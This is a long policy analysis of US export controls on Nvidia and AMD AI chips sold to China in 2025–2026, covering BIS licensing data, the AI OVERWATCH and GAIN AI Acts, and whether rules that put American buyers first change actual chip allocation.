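In January, Nvidia reportedly demanded full payment in advance from Chinese buyers, apparently to protect itself if Beijing blocked the imports. In March, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told investors that Chinese customers had placed orders and that the company had restarted H200 production to fill them, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

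Licensing records that Representative Brian Mast published in November show that Nvidia and AMD asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Nvidia could sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and about as many each to ByteDance and Tencent, according to Vishal Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). AMD could sell similar numbers to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, and 75,000 chips to the ride-hailing company Didi. BIS approved 43,000 chips for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

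None of these chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. BIS was still approving new buyers, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

Nvidia told investors in August to expect no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in the quarter to October. It then sold $2.4 billion of them there. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia again left China out of its forecast for the next quarter, but that doesn't guarantee zero sales, since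 the August forecast had left China out too.

### How many H200s reached China

Press accounts conflict on which chips brought in the $2.4 billion. Eastland wrote that it came from less advanced chips, which suggests that Nvidia earned it from chips weaker than the H200. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) repeated a report that treated the whole sum as H200 revenue. On the earnings call, Kress used the phrase "licensed Hopper products" both for what Nvidia had sold and for what it had stopped shipping. That category includes the H200, the older H100 and the weaker H20, and Financial Express pointed out that Nvidia did not break down the total.

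If all the revenue came from H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them. The actual number could be lower, since some of the revenue may have come from other parts of complete servers. But the 89,000 estimate fits a Reuters report, carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

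Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, they would be worth $16.2 billion. Nvidia has reported far less than that in Chinese sales, so it had probably not yet counted most of them as sold.

| Stage | Number of chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to export | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
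| BIS approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| H200s sold to Chinese buyers | Perhaps 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

AMD accounted for at least about 225,000 of the approvals, leaving at most about 655,000 for Nvidia by May. If the Hong Kong figure is right, Nvidia had sent almost that many chips as far as the Chinese mainland's border.

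### Why so few chips got through

The supply certificates did not stop BIS from approving a large number of chips, even though Nvidia's customers were waiting for newer products all year. The certificates might explain why BIS approved only a quarter of the 3.4 million chips vendors asked for. IFP estimated that the 50% limit could allow around a million H200s and MI325Xs in total, so BIS could not have approved the full request without breaking its own rule.

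However, the number 75,000 recurs so often in the approvals that it looks like a ceiling on what each vendor could sell to each buyer. The January rule has no such ceiling, but BIS could have added one as a licence condition, and Nvidia said its approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". BIS's reasons for cutting or refusing applications would show whether this ceiling or the 50% limit mattered. Investigators could also test the 50% limit against AMD's records, which should show about 450,000 MI325Xs shipped for American use if it exported 225,000.

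The other licence conditions probably caused delays. Nvidia said that review and licensing took more than half a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). In February, Crosley (2026) claimed in *The H200 Paradox*, a data-centre company's blog post, that the State Department was blocking 400,000 chips that the Commerce Department had approved, but this claim has little other support. American conditions can't easily explain why chips got stuck in Hong Kong, because American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so exporters have to satisfy the conditions before shipping there.

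The 25% tariff doesn't seem to have deterred buyers either. Chinese companies had reportedly agreed to the $27,000 price, and Nvidia had their orders by March. The tariff could still have made Nvidia less willing to sell if it had to pay the tariff itself. Customs records would help clarify this and test the Hong Kong story. If 600,000 H200s passed through the United States at that price, the government should have collected about $4 billion.

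Chinese policy best explains the low deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused H200s even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA. Beijing wants its companies to depend less on American technology, and it restricted imports even though they needed more computing power. In May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) also mentioned Beijing's security concerns.

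Some chips got in, so the restrictions were not a complete ban. The figure of 10,000 per company may reflect a quota or a rough average. Beijing seems to be deciding product by product. In late September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia workstation chip (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). All of this evidence is second-hand. The instructions Chinese officials gave to customs and buyers would show whether there was a quota and when it began.

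Nvidia had more H200s than it could get into China, so a shortage of factory capacity can't explain the low deliveries, though it may explain why Nvidia was reluctant to make more. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin, yet that same month Huang said that H200 production had restarted. Nvidia could have stopped production and then resumed it on a smaller scale. Nvidia doesn't publish the dates and wafer numbers needed to tell how much capacity moved in either direction. The only reason Huang is known to have given for the restart is that Chinese customers had placed orders.

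The halt in November may have had a different cause from the slow sales before it. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. American officials reportedly suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Five days later, Nvidia announced both the halt and a new board committee on export compliance. "The timing says quite a lot," the market analyst Dilin Wu said in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, though she added that nobody outside the company knew what had prompted the decision. Nvidia may also have stopped simply because China wouldn't let the chips in.

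### Whether American customers waited longer

No American company is widely known to have blamed a late delivery on an H200 sale to China. This is weak evidence that such sales didn't cause delays, because customers can't see Nvidia's production plans and may not want to quarrel with a supplier they need.

The best reason to suspect that H200 production delayed B200s is that Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s in early 2026, according to IFP. Those chips used 1.5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s if memory supply was completely fixed.

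With hindsight, Nvidia didn't need those extra chips. It reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, nearly eight times the 89,000 it may have sold to China in the October quarter. So the new production could have delayed American orders without increasing sales to China. Nvidia couldn't have known this in January, when it had reason to expect much larger sales.

The chips in Hong Kong may have had a cost for Americans too. At the $4.00 an hour that American clouds charged for an H200 at the end of 2025, renting out 600,000 chips would bring in about $1.7 billion in 30 days, if enough data centres had the space and power to run them. Many data centres probably didn't, and few American companies were buying H200s.

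The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on remote access would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders for chips such as Vera Rubin. If she is right, using parts in H200s for China leaves fewer for other customers, who might not be American.

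Nvidia's delivery records from early 2026 and its decisions about where to use its memory would show whether H200 sales to China delayed any American orders.

### How Congress turned towards a ban

Congress began to act before any of the chips had shipped. On 21 January 2026, six days after the BIS rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the best chips to China and give Congress a role in licences for the rest (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Senators Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version on 30 April, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports it.

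In July, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that included the Act, Forkast reported. The House had passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). A year earlier, the GAIN AI Act had also been in the Senate's bill but not the House's, and negotiators had dropped it.

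This time the scandal at Nvidia helped the bill's supporters. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump lobbied its members, which gave Congress another reason to act. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, Lau and colleagues reported. The White House had not endorsed the Act by early November, but it had contributed provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

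On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave negotiators the last approval they needed, according to Eastland. She reported that the negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act and its two companion measures, one of which covers chip tracking. As of 4 December, they had not released the final defence bill and Congress had not voted on it.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would do

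The version that Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, filed in June shows how the Act was meant to work, though the final text may differ. It covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and the State Department could add others from an existing list. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a "restricted" data-centre chip, which is one that meets any of these tests:

- a TPP of 21,000 or more;
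- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 21;
- a launch after 1 January 2026 and a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a lower TPP combined with a high enough density.

The H200 narrowly avoids this ban. Its TPP is 15,832 and its die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4, and it went on sale before 2026. The B200 is well over the first limit. The launch-date test would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China as fast as the H200, even though BIS could still license the H200.

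Sales of the H200 would nevertheless stop at first, and then face a longer procedure:

1. All existing licences for these countries end on the day the Act becomes law.
2. BIS refuses every new application within one business day, until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.
3. After that, BIS sends Congress each application and proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, with certificates and the analysis behind them.
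4. Congress can block the licence by enacting a joint resolution within 30 days.

The June text sets no deadline for the strategy, so a Commerce Secretary who disliked the sales could keep the freeze in place by not finishing the strategy.

The January rule requires the exporter to certify that supply to American customers won't suffer. The Act would require BIS and other agencies to certify to Congress that the sale won't reduce the availability of chips for Americans. Its text expressly includes high-bandwidth memory, which the January rule's certificate about foundry capacity may not cover. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer doesn't support China's military and that the sale won't harm America's lead in installed computing power.

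Congress would struggle to block a licence. A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. He would usually veto the resolution, since his own administration would have proposed the licence. The notice may matter more than the vote, because Congress would learn the buyer and quantity before the sale. In 2026, that information became public only because Mast used his powers in an unusual way.

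The June text also seems to contain a mistake. If BIS notifies Congress between 10 July and 7 September, when members are often away, it must wait 60 days instead of 30, but a resolution still counts only if Congress enacts it in the first 30. For a notice on 15 July, BIS would have to wait until 13 September, but Congress would have to enact a resolution by 14 August.

Accounts differ on how long the ban on the best chips would last. Crosley described the January version as a two-year ban, Lau and colleagues called the ban permanent, and Eastland put it at 18 months or more for Blackwell-class chips. The June text sets no end date but lets BIS change the technical limits from 24 months after the Commerce Department submits its strategy, so "permanent" and "two-year" are both fair descriptions. The 18 months may be a shortened version of the same waiting period. Eastland's account is the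 latest, so it is the best guide to what Congress will vote on.

The Act also revives the GAIN AI Act's exemption for trusted American companies with data centres abroad. The new version cites the section of the export regulations that contains the main licence requirement for AI chips, avoiding the apparent drafting error in the earlier Banks bill.

### Whether a ban would help Huawei

Nvidia and AMD argue that broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster and make American companies lose a large market. Forkast reported that Huang said the Act would make American firms less competitive. In January, David Sacks agreed with a post saying that it would limit the president's freedom in dealing with China.

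In a statement from the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Warren argued that such sales hurt America now and would do more damage later, because Chinese companies copy American technology and then drive its makers out of business. Mast objected on security grounds, saying that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for video games, but that these chips would shape future warfare.

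Bernstein Research expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from roughly 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50%, according to Mills. Bernstein made these projections before the October quarter's results, and they may not count smuggled chips or the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but the shift from Nvidia to Huawei is clear enough.

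Nvidia can use these figures to argue that Huawei is already winning and that a ban would make the loss permanent. The sponsors can answer that Nvidia's share was collapsing in a year when the American government allowed H200 sales, so permission to sell was not enough to hold back Huawei. The sponsors have the stronger argument for 2026, because Beijing turned away chips that Nvidia had licences to sell. Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period, because years of changing American controls gave Beijing good reason to doubt that it could rely on American suppliers, and another ban would confirm that doubt.

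Beijing might be more willing to accept Blackwell chips than the H200, because they are much faster and Chinese companies are short of computing power. Nvidia asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration did not approve the request, according to Barkha Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). The Act's ban would therefore change little at first, but it would prevent the administration from later allowing Blackwell sales, as it did with the H200 after first refusing.

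## Do the rules add constraints or codify existing practice?

Nvidia argued in 2025 that the GAIN AI Act was unnecessary because the company's foreign sales never deprived American customers of anything. If so, a law that put Americans first would have changed only Nvidia's paperwork. But each rule contains several clauses, and a vendor may already do what one clause requires while doing the opposite of what another requires, so the claim has to be tested separately for each clause.

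### How to test a clause

A clause is a binding constraint if a situation is likely to arise in which following it would send a chip to a different customer than the vendor's current practice would. Otherwise, it codifies existing practice. Confirming which it was requires a record of who received the chips, because a chief executive's description of a queue doesn't prove that.

A clause can also cost vendors money without changing who gets chips. Under the January 2026 rule, a vendor that already served all its American customers first would still have to prove it. That expense may be a good reason to oppose the rule.

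Whether this clause adds a constraint depends on what the vendor would do if the clause were removed and every other rule stayed in place. In 2025, for example, export controls already blocked Nvidia from selling H100s to China. The fact that it didn't fill Chinese orders ahead of American ones is therefore no evidence of how it would have ranked the two groups if it had been free to choose.

### An example with 100,000 chips

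Suppose a vendor can make 100,000 chips a quarter, all of one model. It receives four orders in this sequence: 70,000 from an American cloud company, 20,000 from a buyer in an allied country, 20,000 from a Chinese company and 15,000 from a second American firm. The orders total 125,000, so the vendor can't fill them all this quarter.

| Situation | First American order | Allied order | Chinese order | Late American order |
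|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ordered | 70,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| First in, first out | 70,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Americans ahead of Chinese buyers only | 70,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Americans ahead of all foreign buyers | 70,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Capacity of 130,000, under any of these rules | 70,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

Ranking American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers moves 10,000 chips to the American firm that ordered late. Ranking them ahead of all foreign buyers gives the two American firms all 85,000 chips they ordered, with the last 5,000 coming from the allied buyer. If the vendor has 130,000 chips, it can fill every order, so the ranking makes no difference.

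A rule against Chinese buyers moves the most chips when the shortage is moderate, and can move none when it is severe. It moves either the number of chips the Chinese buyer would have received without the rule or the number Americans would still have been waiting for, whichever is smaller. If the vendor can make only 90,000 chips, the first two orders take them all, so the Chinese company gets nothing with or without the rule, and the rule moves no chips. At 110,000 it moves 15,000, the most it can. At 120,000 it moves only 5,000, because the late American firm would have received the other 10,000 anyway.

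The sequence of orders also matters. If the second American firm had ordered before the Chinese company, it would have received 10,000 chips under first in, first out, the same number as under the rule.

Suppose the American firm that ordered later has no power at its data centre this quarter. Huang says that Nvidia might then serve another customer first. If the rule allows this, the 10,000 chips go to the Chinese company, as they would under first in, first out. If the rule protects the American order whether or not the building is ready, the vendor must store the chips or deliver them to a firm that can't plug them in. Neither the January rule nor the Banks bill mentions whether the buyer can install the chips.

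Storing the 10,000 chips could spare some American customers a delay. Suppose the late firm's building opens next quarter, when the vendor has already promised all 100,000 of its new chips to other customers. With the stored chips, the vendor needs only 5,000 new ones to fill the firm's order for 15,000. If it exported the stored chips, all 15,000 must come from new production, so more customers wait, and some of them may be American. But if next quarter's orders leave 15,000 new chips to spare, the stored chips sit idle for three months without helping any American customer. Whether the export delays an American order therefore depends partly on orders the vendor may not have received yet.

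The other kinds of rule affect the same four orders differently. Once the first 70,000 chips have shipped, the January rule's 50% limit allows 35,000 to go to China. The Chinese company wants only 20,000, so the limit has no effect. If a defence agency placed a rated order for 5,000 chips, the vendor would take them from one or more of the four customers and could choose which.

A country limit doesn't favour American buyers by itself. If the allied country could receive only 10,000 chips, the vendor would sell the other 10,000 to the next customer in the queue, the Chinese company. The American firm further back would benefit only if another rule blocked sales to the Chinese company, as the licensing policy that accompanied the Diffusion Rule normally would have.

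### The main clauses compared

The next table applies the test to the main clauses of the four kinds of rule. The second column relies mostly on Huang's account of Nvidia's queue, so the results might differ for another vendor.

| Clause | What the vendor does now | What the rule requires | When the two differ | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay (January 2026 rule) | Fills orders in sequence | Hold back exports that would delay an American order | Supply is short and an American order is behind a Chinese one | Order, promised and delivery dates for each customer |
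| No diverted capacity (January 2026 rule) | Decides which products to make with the capacity it books | Don't use capacity for China that would otherwise serve Americans | The vendor makes more of an older chip during a shortage | Wafer bookings and production plans from before and after the Chinese order |
| 50% limit (January 2026 rule) | Has no known ratio | Keep exports to China to half of American shipments of the same model | Chinese demand is greater than that | American installation records and exports under every licence |
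| Laboratory test (January 2026 rule) | Sells without an independent American test | Have an independent American laboratory test samples | On every shipment | Laboratory certificates |
| First refusal (GAIN AI Act, not law) | Agrees sales privately | Give public notice and prefer Americans who respond | An American who hasn't ordered would buy the chips | Notices, requests and the vendor's replies |
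| No backlog (GAIN AI Act, not law) | Can export while American orders are late | Export only if no American order for a comparable chip is late | Any such order is late | Purchase orders and quoted lead times |
| Equal terms (GAIN AI Act, not law) | Says it quotes a price and keeps to it | Give foreigners no better terms than Americans | A foreign buyer gets a discount that Americans don't | Contracts and invoices |
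| Rated order (Defense Production Act, in force) | Would serve an agency in its turn | Schedule the order ahead of unrated ones | The agency ordered too late to get its chips on time | Production schedules from before and after the order |
| Country limit (Diffusion Rule, repealed) | Has no known national quota | Stop when a country reaches its cap | Demand there exceeds the cap | Licences, imports and chip locations |
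| Remote-use licence (November 2026 rule) | Tells neoclouds to keep Chinese companies to 49% of clients | Get a licence if Chinese and similar users have more than 12 million TPP | Such users rent 758 or more H200s at one site | The data centre's customer records |

The clause on equal terms comes closest to describing what Nvidia says it already does. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that other chip companies raise prices when demand rises but Nvidia never has. The clause might still have affected some sales. Chinese buyers reportedly accepted a price of $27,000 for an H200. If large American customers were paying the same, Nvidia was already treating both groups alike, but if they were paying $30,000, it would have had to lower their price or raise the Chinese one.

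The laboratory test is clearly a new constraint, and it gives officials more control than it may seem to. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. An exporter that used the laboratory then loses case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has chosen another. A commercial customer would probably not accept a delivery condition like that.

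With the remote-use rule, the law seems to have come before the practice. Nvidia announced its 49% quota after BIS had explained that an exporter needs a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre. The quota keeps Chinese use of a neocloud below half, but not necessarily below the much lower threshold of 12 million TPP. A neocloud that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H200s to Chinese clients could meet Nvidia's quota and still need a licence.

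The clauses on delay and backlog are harder to classify because they affect shipments only when supply is short and a foreign order is ahead of an American one. BIS should already have some of the evidence in the data that exporters submit with their certificates. For each date on which Nvidia shipped H200s to China, officials could list the American orders that were late. If none were late, the clauses changed nothing on that date. If many were, officials would need to know whether the exported chips, or the parts in them, could have filled those orders.

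### What Nvidia said about shortages and American customers

On an earnings call in late August 2025, Huang repeated what he called the "buzz" that H100s and H200s were sold out, and said that large cloud companies were renting capacity from one another. On 2 September, the day Banks and Warren submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment, Nvidia denied on X that it was short of either chip. It said its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that Nvidia had "more than enough" to fill new orders without delay. TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false* includes the full post.

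A cloud company can have no H200s left to rent while Nvidia has plenty to sell, because a new chip needs a building and electricity before anyone can rent it. Huang and Nvidia were describing these two different markets, which answers the objection in 3DTested's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) that chips can't be scarce and plentiful at the same time.

The post also claimed less than it seemed to. It said that H100s and H200s were available, but it said only that making the H20 for China had not reduced the supply of Blackwell chips, which many American customers wanted more. Customers could still have been waiting months for Blackwell chips for other reasons.

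Nvidia also had commercial reasons to deny a shortage. Customers who expect one may turn to AMD, and investors may worry about lost sales. Nvidia's shares were down more than 3% that day, according to Investing.com's *NVIDIA denies H100/H200 shortages* (2025).

In a broader statement that week, Nvidia said the bill was trying to solve "a problem that does not exist" and added, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says 'We never deprive American customers'* (2025)). It also said the United States had always been its largest market and would remain so.

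The American market can be the largest even if some American customers wait behind foreign ones. In the example, American firms receive 70% of the chips under first in, first out, yet one American firm gets none while a Chinese company gets 10,000. The vendor could truthfully say that it never deprives Americans to serve foreigners, because it follows the queue. But the bill would have required it to serve Americans first, not just treat them as well as everyone else.

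In 2025 the difference hardly mattered for Chinese buyers, because export controls largely kept them from competing with Americans for the same chips. Americans could buy H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips, while Nvidia's main AI chip for China was the weaker H20. Nvidia's 2025 statements therefore describe a period when it rarely had to choose between American and Chinese orders for the same chip. The January 2026 rule allowed it to sell the same chip to both groups.

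The chipmaker had to choose between American customers and customers in allied countries, because both could buy its best chips. Filling orders first come, first served would not have given the Americans priority.

In April 2026, however, when Dwarkesh Patel mentioned the long shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, Huang agreed: "We have a shortage of GPUs." He also said that an industry should want demand to exceed supply at any given moment, since the opposite is worse.

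The market had tightened in the seven months between the two statements, so both could have been accurate at the time. But even if Nvidia was right that the problem didn't exist in September 2025, that was a weak reason to reject a bill that would have applied for years, including during the 2026 shortage.

### Huang's testimony and Senator Banks's challenge

Huang visited Washington on 3 December 2025, when Congress was about to settle the defence bill. He told reporters that the country should ensure American companies had "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also called the GAIN AI Act "even more detrimental to the United States" than the AI Diffusion Rule (TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*). On 7 December, congressional leaders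 released a defence bill without the Act (Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025)).

Huang had met privately with Republican senators during the visit. Warren complained that he was lobbying them in secret and wanted him to explain in public why Nvidia would favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed its chips.

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee exactly a year later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He added that Nvidia's responsibility was to comply fully with whatever policy the government chose.

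Banks thought Huang was now endorsing the idea Nvidia had fought. He said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" He also reminded Huang that Huang had called the bill "detrimental". Huang replied that he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the bill's details, Eastland reported.

Banks was right about the remark, which TechRadar had quoted a year earlier. Huang's answer is also awkward for Nvidia, because if he never knew the bill's details, he had little basis for calling it worse than the Diffusion Rule. He may have known them in 2025 and forgotten, or relied on a staff briefing, but neither makes his original criticism more persuasive.

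Still, one can support the principle in Huang's testimony and oppose the GAIN AI Act. Giving America the most advanced chips first can mean selling each new generation to Americans before anyone else, while letting China buy an older one. Under that policy, Nvidia could fill a Chinese order for H200s before a later American one. The bill would have prevented this because it also applied to older chips. Huang's 2025 comment is harder to reconcile with his opposition to the bill, since he said American companies should have the best chips and also be first.

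The promise that America will have more chips than any other country doesn't guarantee that American buyers will be served first either. The United States could keep its large lead in computing power while a particular American start-up waited behind a Chinese company.

### Why oppose a rule that codifies practice?

The GAIN AI Act would have delayed Nvidia's sales even if it never changed who got the chips. Under the Banks bill, a vendor might have waited six weeks for American buyers before it could apply for a licence. If Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China in a quarter, as it did in the October quarter of 2026, and paid 8% a year to finance its inventory, holding all of those chips for six weeks would cost about $22 million. That is more than four times what Banks says Nvidia spent on lobbying. Nvidia could reduce this cost by publishing its notices while the chips were still in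 production.

The paperwork burden is hard to estimate. BIS expected the 100 extra applications a year under the January 2026 rule to take 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes each. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but not to collect evidence about foundry capacity and every American order. The law firm ArentFox Schiff was more realistic when it told exporters that gathering the information needed "even to apply" had a cost.

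Legal risk is a stronger reason for an honest vendor to object. Brookings pointed out that a company might estimate its delivery times cautiously and then find that regulators considered a shorter time to be standard. Even a vendor that always served Americans first might reasonably oppose a law under which it could lose such a dispute and face a large fine.

Nvidia may also have wanted to keep its freedom to choose which customers to supply first. Huang wants Chinese developers to keep using Nvidia's technology, and said during his 2025 visit that Nvidia should offer China the most competitive chips it could. During a shortage, the main value of a sale to China is keeping a customer who might otherwise switch to Huawei. Nvidia might therefore want to fill a Chinese order while an American customer waited. This would explain its opposition to the bill very well, but only if the bill would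 have changed what Nvidia did.

In its public statements, Nvidia put more emphasis on a different concern, that the bill would affect sales worldwide. It called the bill a variation of the Diffusion Rule and warned that it would restrict competition in any industry that used mainstream computing chips. The early Senate text in the Congressional Record gives some support to this concern, because its licence requirement applied well beyond China.

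The November bills removed most of the problem by covering only buyers tied to countries of concern, but Nvidia kept lobbying. It could still point to ways the law might expand. The Banks bill took most of its country list from BIS's own regulations, so it would have covered any country that BIS added to those groups. After 36 months, BIS could also have added new technical criteria for the chips the bill covered. Neither power could easily have extended the bill to allies, because the borrowed lists are for embargoed and similarly restricted countries. A later Congress could have gone further, but it would not have needed the GAIN AI Act to do so.

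Certificates under the January 2026 rule also involve paperwork and legal risk, yet Nvidia and AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips while the rule was in force or about to take effect. Those burdens evidently didn't deter them from selling to China. The bill probably differs most in its condition on backlog, which Nvidia could hardly have met while millions of Blackwell orders were waiting. Under the January rule, Nvidia could rely on undefined terms, and BIS could waive the requirement altogether. Nvidia most likely fought the bill because it expected to lose sales, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist.

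The White House's concerns also suggest that it expected the bill to change what vendors did, not just codify existing practice. According to Akin, it worried that the bill would undermine its strategy of flooding global markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Under one of those deals, from August 2025, the government was to take 15% of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain Chinese sales.

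### Why pass such a rule?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act thought it would add a constraint rather than codify existing practice. The September 2025 text states that Americans were waiting many months for the latest chips, and that production for embargoed countries and their close partners was using up capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that every advanced chip sold abroad was one America couldn't use (Tom's Hardware).

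Carson's claim is too broad. It holds when an American customer wants the chip and can install it, but not when the chip is already finished and no American would buy it. Even then, the vendor might have used the same parts and factory time to make a chip that Americans did want.

A lawmaker who believed Nvidia could still have voted for the bill as insurance. Nvidia's queue is company policy, and the company can change it without telling anyone. It might have a reason to do so if Beijing opened its market and Chinese companies placed huge orders, especially if they paid in full in advance, as Nvidia reportedly demanded for the H200. Nvidia's management can also change suddenly, as it did in November 2026, when Huang was out of office for 11 days. A law would also cover AMD, whose practice outsiders don't know.

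Vendors would bear the compliance costs of this insurance every year, even when supply was ample. It is worthwhile if vendors are reasonably likely to change their practice during a shortage and the change would be hard to detect or reverse afterwards. It does seem hard to detect or reverse, since outsiders can't see the queue and shipped chips are rarely returned. Any estimate of how likely the change is would be a guess about what Nvidia and Beijing will do.

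A law could also be useful for the records it produced. The Banks bill would have required BIS to write rules on record-keeping and on penalties for hiding important facts. Those records would have shown whether Nvidia's account of its queue was accurate. But if records were the main purpose, Congress could have required vendors to report late American orders whenever they exported to China. A reporting requirement would have caused less delay than a right of first refusal, and Nvidia would have found it harder to oppose because it said such late orders never happened.

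### Which American buyers would gain

In the example, an American cloud company that orders early gains nothing from the priority rules, because it gets its 70,000 chips in every case. The rules help the firm that ordered late. That firm is more likely to be a smaller cloud company or a laboratory whose needs grew unexpectedly than a company like Microsoft, which plans its purchases years ahead. This makes it more likely that Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act mainly for its exemption for data centres abroad.

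MeriTalk's *Senators Push GAIN AI Act to Prioritize US Access to AI Chips* reported that Warren presented the bill as a way to help small businesses and start-ups. However, the bill let the vendor choose between American buyers.

Suppose the late American order in the example is really two orders, 12,000 chips for a neocloud and 3,000 for a start-up. Putting Americans ahead of the Chinese company frees 10,000 chips for the two of them:

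| How the vendor divides 10,000 chips | Neocloud | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence, neocloud first | 10,000 | 0 |
| In sequence, start-up first | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| In proportion to the orders | 8,000 | 2,000 |

All three divisions would put Americans ahead of the Chinese company, and in one of them the start-up gets nothing. Huang told Patel that a customer can buy a single rack of equipment, or even one graphics card, as easily as a hundred billion dollars' worth. That suggests Nvidia doesn't turn small customers away, though it may not serve them soon. A start-up also needs cash and a building with power, and it would have had only 15 business days to take material steps towards the purchase.

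Many start-ups rent chips instead of buying them. They would gain only if the extra chips lowered rental prices, and 10,000 chips are probably less than 1% of what Nvidia sells in a quarter. Keeping several hundred thousand H200s in America might lower rental prices if cloud companies had the electricity to run them.

Large buyers could make it harder for others to benefit if their orders for unfinished buildings counted as backlog, because a vendor might then have to hold chips for them. A rule that let the vendor skip customers who weren't ready would release those chips. But a small American firm would get them only if it was next in the queue or the rule put it ahead of the Chinese buyer.
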